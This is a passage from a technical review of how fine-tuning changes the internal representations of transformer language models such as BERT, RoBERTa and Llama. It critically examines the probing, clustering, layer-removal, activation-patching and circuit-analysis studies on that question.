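| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 95.6 | 60.4 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 95.8 | 84.3 |
| XLNet, base | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| XLNet, SST-2 | 95.0 | 35.2 |
| XLNet, QNLI | 94.7 | 10.3 |

The base models encode this information redundantly, and even the 500 least useful neurons are enough to tag more than 90% of words correctly. Fine-tuning left that redundancy intact in BERT but destroyed much of it in RoBERTa and XLNet. The highest-ranked neurons remained almost as accurate as before in all three models. Across the six tasks, their accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points in RoBERTa and 1.8 in XLNet.

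This also shows that a probe with access to every layer can miss a large loss in the upper layers. The highest-ranked neurons alone would suggest that XLNet had lost almost no information about parts of speech, even though the performance of probes on its upper layers had collapsed. The edge probes on BERT may miss a similar, probably smaller, loss.

A control task with random tags gives another reason to prefer the small sets of neurons. With all 9,984 neurons of BERT, the probe's accuracy was 96.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and about 82% on the random ones, a selectivity of 14.45 points. With the best 500 neurons, its accuracy on the random tags was about 64%, while its accuracy on the real ones hardly changed.

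### Did the neurons move down?

In RoBERTa and XLNet, but not in BERT, the highest-ranked neurons came more often from lower layers after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues describe this shift as a relocation of linguistic neurons from higher to lower layers. It was largest for chunking in the RoBERTa model tuned on SST-2 and the XLNet model tuned on QNLI.

The ranking can't establish that lower layers took over work from the upper ones, as "relocation" suggests, because it always selects the same number of neurons. If neurons in the upper layers become useless for chunking, neurons from lower layers take their places on the list, even if they haven't changed. Single-layer probes point to this simpler explanation. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the fine-tuned models did not reach the base model's accuracy at any layer, although the shortfall at the best layers was under 2%. If information had moved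 down, one would expect some lower layer to have improved.

The 2021 study attributes the difference between the models to redundancy. In BERT, many neurons each respond to several linguistic properties, while XLNet concentrates each property in fewer neurons, so losing some of them does more damage. The table supports this explanation for XLNet, whose lowest-ranked neurons were already the weakest before fine-tuning. The explanation doesn't fit RoBERTa, whose lowest-ranked neurons started out slightly better than BERT's (95.3 compared with 94.9) and then fell to 60.4 on SST-2. Some other difference between RoBERTa and BERT must be responsible, perhaps RoBERTa's longer pretraining or its lack of a pretraining task that uses the first token, but these experiments don't test either.

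### Probes on whole sentences

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for properties of whole sentences, rather than properties of words such as part of speech and phrase type. In each of their three tasks, the probe predicts whether a sentence has been altered. Altered sentences have two neighbouring words swapped in the bigram shift task, a noun or verb replaced by another in odd-man-out, and the order of two clauses reversed in coordination inversion.

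They trained two versions of a linear probe on every layer, one using only the [CLS] vector (or RoBERTa's equivalent) and the other using the average of all the token vectors. The fine-tuning tasks included CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2. The table gives the change in accuracy on bigram shift, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, [CLS] | CoLA, average | SST-2, [CLS] | SST-2, average |
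|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Word order matters much more for grammar than for sentiment, so the signs are as expected. For layers 0 to 6, the average vectors all changed by less than one point. Each figure is a mean over six layers, so either all six changed by the same amount or at least one changed by more than the table shows.

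The information behind most of the gains from fine-tuning on CoLA was already in the layer, and fine-tuning seems to have gathered more of it into the [CLS] vector. Even after fine-tuning, probes did not do significantly better on that vector than on the average of the base model's token vectors. RoBERTa's attention patterns support this explanation. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CoLA using the [CLS] vector, the [CLS] token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers, but it changed little when they used the average vector instead.

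The losses from SST-2 are harder to explain in this way, because they also appear in the average vectors, which don't depend on what [CLS] has gathered. RoBERTa again lost the most. Over the three probe tasks, the average vectors in its upper half lost 4.1 points, compared with 2.4 in ALBERT and 1.7 in BERT. RoBERTa also lost more than BERT in the word-level probes, though the losses here are far smaller than the fall of more than 35% there. One difference is that Mosbach and colleagues trained for a single pass over SST-2.

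Fine-tuning on SQuAD also lowered the scores, again more in RoBERTa than in BERT. On bigram shift, the scores for the [CLS] vectors in the upper half fell by 4.33 points in RoBERTa and 1.50 in BERT. Fine-tuning on RTE had little effect, except that the score for RoBERTa's [CLS] vectors on coordination inversion rose by 3.27 points. The score for the average vectors fell by 0.48 on the same task, so this gain too probably reflects the information gathered in [CLS].

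Mosbach and colleagues point out that a lower probe score could mean that fine-tuning removed the information, or that the information remains but a linear probe can no longer separate it.

### Old probes and fresh ones

A probe can also fail because it is applied in the wrong place. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, separated this problem from a real loss of information. They trained a small neural network for each of 34 semantic classes, using the vectors of the base BERT, to predict which classes a word belongs to in its context. For example, "Apple" is an organisation in "Apple stock rises" and a food in "Apple juice is healthy".

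They then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, SST-2 and MRPC. For each fine-tuned model, they tested the old probes unchanged on the new vectors and also trained fresh probes on those vectors.

For the top layer of the part-of-speech tagger, the old probes' F1 score dropped from 0.835 to 0.072, while fresh probes scored 0.735. So 87% of the apparent loss came from a change in how the layer represents semantic classes, and only the remaining 0.100 could be a loss of information. A probe depends on particular directions in the latent space, so an old probe can miss information that fine-tuning has moved to other directions.

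Zhao and colleagues conclude that the knowledge from pretraining is well preserved, which somewhat overstates the result for the tagger. A crude substitute for BERT, which averages the embedding-layer vectors of all the word pieces in the sentence, scored only about 0.16 below BERT's top layer, so the tagger's drop of 0.100 is more than half of BERT's advantage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tagger's upper layers lost semantic information to make room for syntactic information.

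The other three models did better. Fresh probes scored very slightly lower after fine-tuning on SST-2 and named entity recognition, and slightly higher after MRPC. The old probes' scores fell more after fine-tuning on the two tasks that label individual words than after SST-2 and MRPC, whose classification heads read only [CLS]. The lower layers changed little in any of the models.

The output layer that BERT uses to predict hidden words in pretraining works like a probe trained before fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues put this layer back on top of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models and found that they had become worse at predicting hidden words, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. This confirms that the top-layer vectors changed. But since the output layer wasn't retrained on the changed vectors, the result doesn't show how much information about the hidden words they had lost.

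### How a grouping can vanish while the information stays

The clustering study reports that linguistic knowledge largely vanishes from the higher layers, while Merchant and colleagues report that it survives. Both can be right about the same layer. Suppose an upper layer represents each word with two numbers, the first for the label of the text and the second for the word's class, and that 100 words lie close to each of these points:

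| Words | Vector |
|---|---|
| Nouns in positive reviews | (5, 0.5) |
| Verbs in positive reviews | (5, −0.5) |
| Nouns in negative reviews | (−5, 0.5) |
| Verbs in negative reviews | (−5, −0.5) |

Nouns and verbs from reviews with the same label are 1 apart, while words from reviews with opposite labels are at least 10 apart. Under Ward's criterion, merging the nouns and verbs from positive reviews adds 50 to the total squared distance, while merging the nouns from positive and negative reviews adds 5,000. If the algorithm stops at two clusters, it therefore returns one for each label. Each cluster is half nouns and half verbs, far below the 95% needed to match a part of speech. Yet a linear probe that predicts "noun" whenever the second number is positive classifies every word correctly.

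Suppose the sizes were reversed in the base model, with ±0.5 for the label and ±5 for the word class. Its two clusters would then be nouns and verbs. Fine-tuning would replace a perfect grouping by word class with a perfect grouping by label, but linear probes for both properties would score 100% before and after. This is possible because clustering depends on which differences are large, while a probe can use a small difference as long as it is consistent.

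This illustration uses two clusters, while the study used 600, and the number affects the result. With four clusters, the algorithm would keep the four groups separate, and every cluster would match both a label and a word class. In a real layer, though, words differ in many more ways, and the clusters may not capture them all. If the words also had a third number, 2 in reviews about the acting and −2 in reviews about the music, four clusters would divide them by label and topic and still mix nouns with verbs. That so few of the 600 clusters matched a part of speech suggests word class had become minor compared with many other differences, not just the label.

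ALBERT may be a real example of this. After fine-tuning on SST-2, it lost four fifths of its part-of-speech clusters, and the rest were in the lowest layers. But in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, linear probes on the average vectors in the upper half of its layers lost only 1.5 to 2.8 points. The comparison is loose because the probes tested properties of sentences and the two studies used different releases of ALBERT.

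A probe can also miss very small differences. If the second number in the table were ±0.005 instead of ±0.5, the same boundary would still separate nouns from verbs perfectly, but a linear probe would need a weight 100 times as large to be equally confident. The 2021 study penalised large weights and stopped training its probes after ten passes over the data. Some of the collapse in XLNet and RoBERTa could therefore come from linguistic differences that shrank without disappearing. Rescaling every direction of a layer to the same spread before training the probe would help show how much.

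The studies also used different texts. The clusters came from the reviews and posts the models had trained on, while the word-level probes mostly used news, web pages and Wikipedia. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes a model's representations more on the task's own kind of text, so the choice of text may explain part of the contrast between "vanishes" and "survives". Clustering the words of unseen film reviews and training probes on the same vectors would remove this difference in text.

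## Interventions on layers, words and components

A probe can recover parts of speech from a layer even if the model never uses them. Similarly, a sentiment model's representations of words may group by label in layer 11 without affecting its prediction. To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers have to change a part of the model or its input, such as a layer, a single attention head or a word, and see whether the prediction changes.

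### Freezing and truncating BERT

RSA scores show that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers, but they don't show whether the task needs those changes. Merchant and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. In the first, they froze the embeddings and the bottom k layers at their pretrained weights and fine-tuned everything above.

On MNLI, accuracy didn't drop significantly until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, the F1 score dropped significantly once three or fewer layers could change. The parser's score fell with fewer layers frozen than on either of these tasks. This order matches the RSA results, where MNLI changed the model least and parsing changed it most deeply.

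Freezing the lower layers tests whether changing only the upper layers is enough. It is for MNLI, so the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to the lower layers are hardly necessary for that task. The experiment can't show that the changes must happen near the output, because freezing always starts at the bottom and the number of trainable layers therefore varies with their position. The drop in performance on SQuAD with three trainable layers may occur simply because three are too few, wherever they are. Freezing the top layers and training the bottom ones would separate the two explanations.

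A frozen model can also benefit from features that pretraining left in its top layers. To rule this out, Merchant and colleagues removed the top layers and fine-tuned the rest. They report that three layers were enough for performance comparable to the full model on MNLI, and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more. They are more cautious in the caption of their plot, where they write that MNLI and SQuAD approach full performance by layer 6.

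They conclude that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. If a BERT truncated to three layers can do the task, whatever layers 10 to 12 contribute in the full model doesn't depend on their particular pretrained weights. The truncated model's head sits on layer 3, so that layer presumably takes on the task-specific work, though nobody in these studies clustered a truncated model to check.

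### Removing the top or the bottom half

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, compared several ways of choosing which layers to drop. They dropped layers from the pretrained model, added a new classification head, and then fine-tuned for three passes over the data. When they dropped half the layers, dropping the top half reduced performance the least, lowering the average score on seven GLUE tasks by 2.91 points for BERT and 1.81 for XLNet. Dropping the bottom layers was the worst choice for every model.

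Durrani and colleagues (2021) followed this procedure and compared the two halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Task | All 12 layers | Without top six | Without bottom six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 88.1 |
| BERT | MNLI | 84.0 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| BERT | QNLI | 91.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 83.7 |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 86.4 | 84.4 | 61.6 |
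| RoBERTa | QNLI | 91.7 | 90.0 | 63.7 |
| XLNet | SST-2 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 87.5 |
| XLNet | MNLI | 86.0 | 83.5 | 68.1 |
| XLNet | QNLI | 90.4 | 88.0 | 83.0 |

RoBERTa loses 2 points on MNLI when its top six layers are removed and almost 25 when its bottom six are removed. The six-layer BERT loses about 3 points on the same task. Merchant and colleagues call performance with three layers "comparable", so they must be allowing for a larger loss than that, unless differences in training explain the gap.

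The researchers removed pretrained layers before fine-tuning, so they never removed a layer that had shifted toward the output classes. The table shows that a RoBERTa without layers 7 to 12 can learn MNLI nearly as well as the full model, but not how much a fine-tuned 12-layer model relies on those layers. Hao and colleagues tested this more directly by resetting single layers of a fine-tuned BERT, and their results suggested that it relies most on its middle and upper layers.

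Durrani and colleagues explain the large losses in the right-hand column by their probe results, in which fine-tuned RoBERTa and XLNet kept linguistic knowledge mainly in the lower layers. RoBERTa would then lose nearly all of it when the bottom half is removed. However, the models were pruned before they were fine-tuned, so the relevant layers are those of the base models, and the base RoBERTa encoded parts of speech about as redundantly as BERT. XLNet doesn't fit the explanation well either, since it loses 7.4 points on QNLI, the same as BERT.

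A simpler cause may be that removing the bottom half gives layer 7 unfamiliar input. It then receives vectors straight from the embedding layer, which it never did in pretraining, and has to adapt within three training passes. Removing the top half leaves every remaining layer with its usual input. Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch for their other strategies and found that training longer than three passes didn't help. Other factors can outweigh the mismatch, though. When they dropped only two layers, removing 9 and 11 did less harm than removing 11 and 12, even though it gives layers 10 and 12 unfamiliar input.

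Small differences in these tables also call for caution. RoBERTa scored 1.26 points higher on SST-2 without its top two layers than with them, but the development set has only 872 sentences, so the gain amounts to 11 more correct classifications.

In one of their strategies, Sajjad and colleagues dropped the layers where the [CLS] vectors before and after the layer had the highest cosine similarity, which directly tested whether layers that change the vector little are unimportant. This worked well in XLNet, where it selected layers 9 to 11, but hurt performance in BERT, where it selected layers 3 and 5 first. A layer can leave the [CLS] vector almost unchanged and still make necessary changes to the vectors of other words. The strategy measures change from one layer to the next rather than change through fine-tuning, but in both cases the size of the change is an unreliable guide to a layer's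 importance.

### Putting words in front of a text

The clustering study by Durrani and colleagues includes a test of whether label-aligned clusters have any connection with predictions. They took the words of a positive cluster and put each one in front of texts that the model had classified as negative. If C is the set of words and S the set of texts, the flipping accuracy is

F(C, S) = (number of predictions that flip) / (|C| · |S|)

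Combining a cluster of 20 words with 100 negative texts gives 2,000 altered texts. If the model now classifies 840 of them as positive, the flipping accuracy is 42%. The researchers started from positive texts for negative clusters, and they used toxic and non-toxic clusters in the same way for hate speech.

They computed this score for every label-aligned cluster in layers 10 to 12 on a small held-out set, then reported the average for the top five clusters of each class on the test set. The table gives the range over the three layers, in per cent.

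| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.2–43.6 | 41.0–44.7 | 41.5–65.2 | 6.7–11.2 |
| XLM-R | 41.7–43.0 | 29.7–33.7 | 38.9–69.0 | 7.2–9.6 |
| ALBERT | 69.2–77.2 | 69.6–74.2 | 65.4–91.5 | 0 |

Adding a single word therefore often changes a model's prediction, and in ALBERT it usually does. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on lexical triggers, ALBERT most of all.

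The test has no baseline, such as random words, words from neutral clusters, or ordinary sentiment words from a dictionary. If "dull" and "awful" from a word list also flipped 43% of BERT's positive predictions, the clusters would add nothing to the list. The comparison between models is also uncontrolled, because each model's clusters contain different words. ALBERT may be more sensitive to single words, or its best clusters may contain stronger ones. Putting the same words in front of the same texts for all three models would show which explanation is right.

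A flipped prediction is also not always a mistake. Putting "terrible" in front of "The film is a delight" makes the right label unclear. The problem is worse in hate speech detection, because some toxic clusters consist largely of slurs. Putting a slur in front of a harmless post may well make it toxic, so a model that changes its prediction could be right.

This could also explain the asymmetry in the last two columns. A slur can make a harmless post toxic, but a friendly word doesn't make an abusive post harmless, so even a perfect classifier would show much the same pattern. ALBERT's 0% is equally compatible with a classifier that takes the whole post into account and one that simply labels any post containing a slur as toxic. Testing on texts that quote or discuss slurs without using them as abuse would help distinguish the two.

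Even with a good baseline, the test would measure the effect of words rather than clusters, because it changes the input text and the model then computes new vectors. "Film" in front of a negative review has a different vector from the "film" in the positive cluster, so the added word may not fall in that cluster.

A high flipping accuracy is not evidence that the model uses a cluster, as the results for layer 12 show. The usual classification head reads only [CLS] in that layer, so the clusters of ordinary words there can't affect the prediction. Yet words from BERT's layer-12 clusters flipped 43% to 45% of its sentiment predictions, as many as words from layers 10 and 11. The highest figure in the study, 91.5%, also comes from layer 12.

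A direct test would replace the layer 10 or 11 vectors of words in a positive cluster with the average vector of a negative cluster, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the prediction flips. The same replacement with a neutral cluster would serve as a baseline. Until someone runs such a test, the word experiment supports only the conclusion that these models respond strongly to certain single words, and that some of these words appear in label-aligned clusters.

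### Where decoders change most

Researchers have recently intervened inside decoder models. In a September 2026 paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: SST-2 and Yelp for sentiment, SQuAD and CoQA for question answering, and KDE4 and Tatoeba for English-to-French translation. They then asked whether the layers that change most are also the ones the task depends on.

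They measured change by comparing each layer's token vectors before and after fine-tuning, using the general approach of linear CKA. For every model and dataset, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers (about the last three of Llama-2-7B's 32), where the similarity scores seem to have been about 0.7 to 0.9. As with instruction tuning, the change is concentrated near the output even for translation, which has no output classes.

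They also used the logit lens. A decoder normally passes only its last-layer vector through the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that output layer to the vectors of earlier layers. For example, if a review is positive and the vector at layer 6 already produces a higher score for "positive" than for "negative", layer 6 counts as correct for that review. Repeating this for every layer and many texts shows how early the answer can be decoded. They measured accuracy for sentiment and, for the other two tasks, the similarity between the decoded text and the reference answer.

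The early layers did worse than the later ones in both the base and the fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning improved the results mostly in the later layers. For sentiment, this fits the idea that upper layers move toward the output classes, since their vectors become easier to read as the correct label. But the improvement also appeared in translation, so it may reflect a more general move toward whatever the model has to write next.

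The logit lens can miss information, just as an old probe can when applied to new vectors. For example, an early layer might separate positive from negative reviews along directions that the output layer ignores. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the output layer, and added the CKA comparison for that reason.

They also infer from the stability of the early layers that fine-tuning does not affect core capabilities, but their results on other tasks contradict this. After fine-tuning on SST-2, Llama-3.2-1B lost 99% of its performance on the Tatoeba translations.

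### Edge attribution patching

To find the parts that matter for a task, Li and colleagues treated each model as a network of components: the embeddings, the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the final output. Each component adds its result to a running total that later components take as input. An edge from component u to component v represents what u contributes to the input of v.

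The most direct way to test an edge from u to v is activation patching. Researchers run the model on a normal text, then on a corrupted one that lacks the crucial information, such as "a sometimes X film" in place of "a sometimes tedious film". They then run the normal text again, but give v the contribution that u made in the corrupted run. If the model's output favours the right answer less than before, the edge matters.

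A model has a great many edges, and this procedure needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. Let M be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. With x as the normal text and x′ as the corrupted one, the importance of the edge is

S(u→v) = | average over x of ∇ᵥM(x) · (aᵤ(x) − aᵤ(x′)) |

Here aᵤ is what u contributes to the input of v, and ∇ᵥM is the rate at which M changes with that input. For example, if the contribution is (1.0, 0.4) for the normal text and (0.5, 0.6) for the corrupted one, the difference is (0.5, −0.2). With a gradient of (2, 1), swapping in the corrupted contribution should lower M by about 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. This estimate assumes that M changes linearly with the input, which is only roughly true for large differences.

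For sentiment, Li and colleagues masked up to three words per review that signaled the sentiment, as chosen by another language model. For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked every English word. Using other filler words instead of the mask gave similar rankings of the edges in GPT-2 Small, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.72.

They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges of each model. When they set the contributions of all other edges to zero, the models retained at least 90% of their performance. When they instead patched the 400 edges with corrupted contributions, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

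The second check confirms that the chosen edges matter more than random ones in all twelve combinations of model and task tested. But corrupting random edges causes a surprisingly large loss. Llama-2-7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, which makes over 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers, so 400 random edges are a tiny sample. It is hard to see why corrupting them removes more than half of the model's performance when deleting nearly everything outside the top 400 removes at most a tenth. Corrupted contributions may disrupt the later components in a way that zeros don't, but the paper doesn't examine this.

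### Change and importance in different layers

When Li and colleagues added up the scores of the top 400 edges by layer, many layers had little or no importance. They summarised the spread with a normalised entropy. If pₗ is layer l's share of the total and L the number of layers, it is

H = −Σₗ pₗ ln pₗ / ln L

This measure is 1 if all layers are equally important and 0 if one layer has all the importance. For their models, it was between 0.40 and 0.74. In a 12-layer model, an even split over three layers would give 0.44, and an even split over six would give 0.72. The changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the importance figures leave out every edge below the top 400, while the attention figures include every head.

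The important layers were often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe change and importance as only weakly correlated, but they don't report a correlation between the two across layers. The plots that support the statement compare importance with changes in attention, and the CKA curves are in a separate plot. The correlation coefficients in the paper concern other questions, such as the choice of filler word. The researchers had one value of each kind per layer, so they could easily have computed a rank correlation for every model and dataset, which would make the main claim much firmer.

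The claim, if right, is unsurprising, because a component's importance to a task can differ from how much fine-tuning changed it. For example, a sentiment model might depend entirely on a layer 5 head that already picked out evaluative adjectives in the base model and that fine-tuning left untouched. Attribution patching would rank that head near the top, while a similarity score would show no change. Conversely, the last layer may contribute little itself even if it has changed a lot through accumulated changes in the layers below.

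Attribution patching on the fine-tuned model measures how important a component is for a task, which differs from how important fine-tuning's changes to it are. It would give a high score to components that the model learned in pretraining and kept through fine-tuning, and it can't show that the changes in the upper layers have no effect.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also intervened on training. They fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on another, for 24 pairs of tasks. Performance on the second task generally fell, and it fell more when the two tasks had more of their important components in common (the correlation was 0.5 for GPT-2 Small). They then froze the shared components and repeated the fine-tuning. In all nine combinations they report, which cover two of the models, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

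They take this as evidence that changes to the shared components cause the interference. It may be, but freezing any components limits how much training can change the model. Without a run that freezes an equal number of random components, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from freezing the shared ones.

The study covers only three kinds of task and no model above 7 billion parameters. It is also the only study here that measures both change and importance in the same fine-tuned models, so its main result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

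### Reuse of a pretrained mechanism

If fine-tuned models depend largely on mechanisms from pretraining, the same mechanisms should be present in the base model and its fine-tuned versions. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for them in Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it, one on user conversations and two on arithmetic. The models had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. Given "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on, followed by "Box F contains the", a model should continue with "apple".

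The researchers used a version of activation patching to find a circuit, a small set of components that can do the task alone. It contains 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information around the earlier mention of the box. The second works out the position of the right object in the list, the third carries that position to the end of the text, and the fourth uses it to look up the object. To confirm that the middle groups carry a position rather than a name, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on a different text. The model then named the object in the original list at the position the right object had in the other text.

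They found the circuit in the base model and tested the same circuit in the fine-tuned models. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output, which carries no information about the particular text.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
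| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The old circuit reproduces 88% to 97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score about zero. This is strong evidence that the old circuit survives fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran a new search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. They report that the additional heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning kept the method but more than doubled the number of heads that carry it out.

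In the last step of their study, Prakash and colleagues ran the same text through the base model and a model fine-tuned on arithmetic, then copied the outputs of chosen heads from the tuned model into the base model. Copying from the heads that look up the object was enough to raise the base model to the tuned model's accuracy, and copying from the heads that carry the position also helped a good deal. This experiment, which work on label-aligned clusters lacks, shows that a specific change from fine-tuning causes the better performance, which cannot be established from a similarity score or from attribution patching on a single model.

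The experiment covers only one task, which is unusual for this purpose because the models had trained on conversations or arithmetic, never on boxes. Nothing in that training favored replacing the mechanism. A sentiment model trains directly on its output classes, so the result may not apply to it.

### A thin layer of new behaviour

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied models that were trained on the new task. They used small artificial tasks for which they knew exactly what the base model could do. In one task, the base model counts how often a certain letter occurs in a string, and fine-tuning teaches it to count another letter.

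In some of the training data, the number of a's and the number of b's always differ by the same amount. Suppose the base model counts a's, the new task is to count b's, and every training string has two more b's than a's. The model can then keep counting a's and add two. It gets every training string right but wrongly answers six for a string with four of each. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

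In one study, wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons. Pruning these made the model go back to its old task and lose the ability to do the new one. A linear probe could also still read the old answer from the fine-tuned model. Further training a fine-tuned model on some of its pretraining data restored the old ability after a few steps. Results were similar in language models trained on simple children's stories.

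When the old ability was only loosely relevant to the new task, the researchers could often trace the wrapper to components in the second half of the model. This resembles the division between lower and upper layers in BERT. A sentiment model might recognise praise and criticism with features from pretraining, then convert them into a positive or negative label in its upper layers.

Changes in the upper layers could matter even if Li and colleagues are right about where the important components lie. Components that predate fine-tuning could do most of the computation throughout the model, while a small step in the upper layers produces the difference between the old behaviour and the new. Pruning detects that step because it compares behaviour with and without it, whereas a ranking of everything the task needs may place it well below the older components.

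For sentiment models this remains a hypothesis, because Jain and colleagues deliberately built the shortcut into some of their data, and a string of letters is far simpler than a film review. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study which found that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks mainly rearranged the connections between components rather than adding or removing components. Such changes would be hard to undo by pruning a few neurons.

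Copying vectors between models, as Prakash and colleagues did, could test the idea on SST-2. One would run a fine-tuned BERT on a review, replace the vectors at one layer with those of the base model, and let the fine-tuned layers above process them, then repeat this for each layer. If the prediction stayed the same after replacement at layer 6 but changed after replacement at layer 10, the changes fine-tuning made between those layers would be necessary for the prediction. Replacing only the vectors of words in label-aligned clusters, and leaving [CLS] alone, would show whether those words contribute to the prediction.

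## Tasks and conditions where the shift is weaker

When Durrani and colleagues clustered the words of models fine-tuned on MNLI, they found no clusters that followed the labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral). The upper layers of these models still shared few clusters with the base model and had lost most of their part-of-speech clusters. An MNLI model can therefore lose its earlier grouping of words without gaining one by output class, at least as far as this method can detect.

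It is unclear whether affinity with the labels was entirely absent. Durrani and colleagues report none in their main text but refer to "low matches" in their limitations section, and they give no counts for MNLI.

### Relations, phrases and a strict threshold

Durrani and colleagues suggest that the shift is weaker for MNLI because of the nature of the task. Sentiment and hate speech models can rely on individual words that indicate the label, while an MNLI model has to relate a premise to a hypothesis. The design of MNLI supports this explanation. Its writers produced one hypothesis per label for every premise, so the words of a premise occur about equally often under all three labels. A layer can therefore sort the vectors of those words by label only if it brings in information from the hypothesis.

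Some words in MNLI do hint at the label, though. Merchant and colleagues cite work in which models relied on shortcuts such as the overlap between two texts or the labels that particular words tend to appear with. If "never" occurred mostly in contradictions, a model could use the word to predict that label. But a cluster of such words would still count as neutral unless 95% of its members came from contradictions.

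Durrani and colleagues propose a matching rule that models the interaction between premise and hypothesis. A simple version would take each word that occurs in both texts, such as "met", subtract its vector in the premise from its vector in the hypothesis, and cluster the differences. If the differences grouped by label, the word vectors would contain the relation between the two texts in a form that ordinary clustering misses.

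They also speculate that MNLI models organise phrases rather than single words. But sentiment also depends on phrases ("far from a delight"), and label-aligned clusters still appeared for that task. Clustering words doesn't exclude phrases entirely, because a word's upper-layer vector also contains information from the words around it. Averaging the vectors within each phrase and clustering the averages would test the idea.

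The 95% threshold may also be harder to reach on MNLI because models make more mistakes there. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned BERT to 93% accuracy on SST-2 and 83% on MNLI. Suppose a layer sorts texts perfectly by the label the model predicts, and a cluster contains one word from each of 40 texts with the same predicted label. The cluster passes only if that is the true label of at least 38 of the texts. If errors are independent, the chance of this is 46% at the SST-2 accuracy and only 2% at the MNLI accuracy. The real gap is probably smaller, because these accuracies are for unseen texts and Durrani and colleagues clustered training texts. Comparing the clusters with predicted labels instead of true ones would remove the problem.

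### The class in the [CLS] vector

The head of an MNLI model takes only the top-layer [CLS] vector as input and labels 83% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing, so these vectors must separate the classes fairly well. Durrani and colleagues describe clustering words and never mention [CLS], so they probably left it out. Given their result, the [CLS] vectors in a layer could still group by label while the word vectors stay mixed.

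This can't be the whole explanation, because a sentiment head also reads only [CLS], yet the ordinary words regrouped in the sentiment model. Perhaps it helps a sentiment model to mark words of praise and criticism before [CLS] collects them, while an MNLI model determines the label only when [CLS] combines the two texts, though no experiment here tests this.

A later study with three of the same researchers did cluster [CLS]. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) treated each text's [CLS] token as one more word. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R on part-of-speech tagging, toxicity classification, film-review sentiment and MNLI. To explain a prediction, they identified the tokens that contributed most to it and looked up their clusters. For one negative film review, the cluster at layer 0 of RoBERTa contained comparative and superlative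 adjectives of both sentiments. The cluster at layer 6 contained negative adjectives and adverbs, and the one at layer 12 contained only [CLS] vectors from related reviews.

[CLS] was bound to rank as the most important token at layer 12 because the classification head takes only its vector as input. Yu and colleagues report consistent results across their tasks, but they measured how well clusters explain predictions, not how many clusters align with labels. Applying the 95% rule separately to [CLS] vectors and word vectors from unseen MNLI pairs would answer the question directly.

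Yu and colleagues also manipulated the representations behind the most important cluster and changed up to 46% of predictions. This intervenes on the model's own vectors, unlike putting extra words in front of a text. But if the manipulated vectors are top-layer [CLS] vectors, the result doesn't show that clusters of ordinary words matter.

Other work on inference tasks suggests that the last [CLS] vector contains nearly all the class information found in [CLS] at any layer. In *Utilizing BERT Intermediate Layers for Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis* (2020), combining the [CLS] vectors of BERT's intermediate layers raised accuracy by at most 0.24 points over ordinary BERT on SNLI, an older dataset with the same three labels as MNLI.

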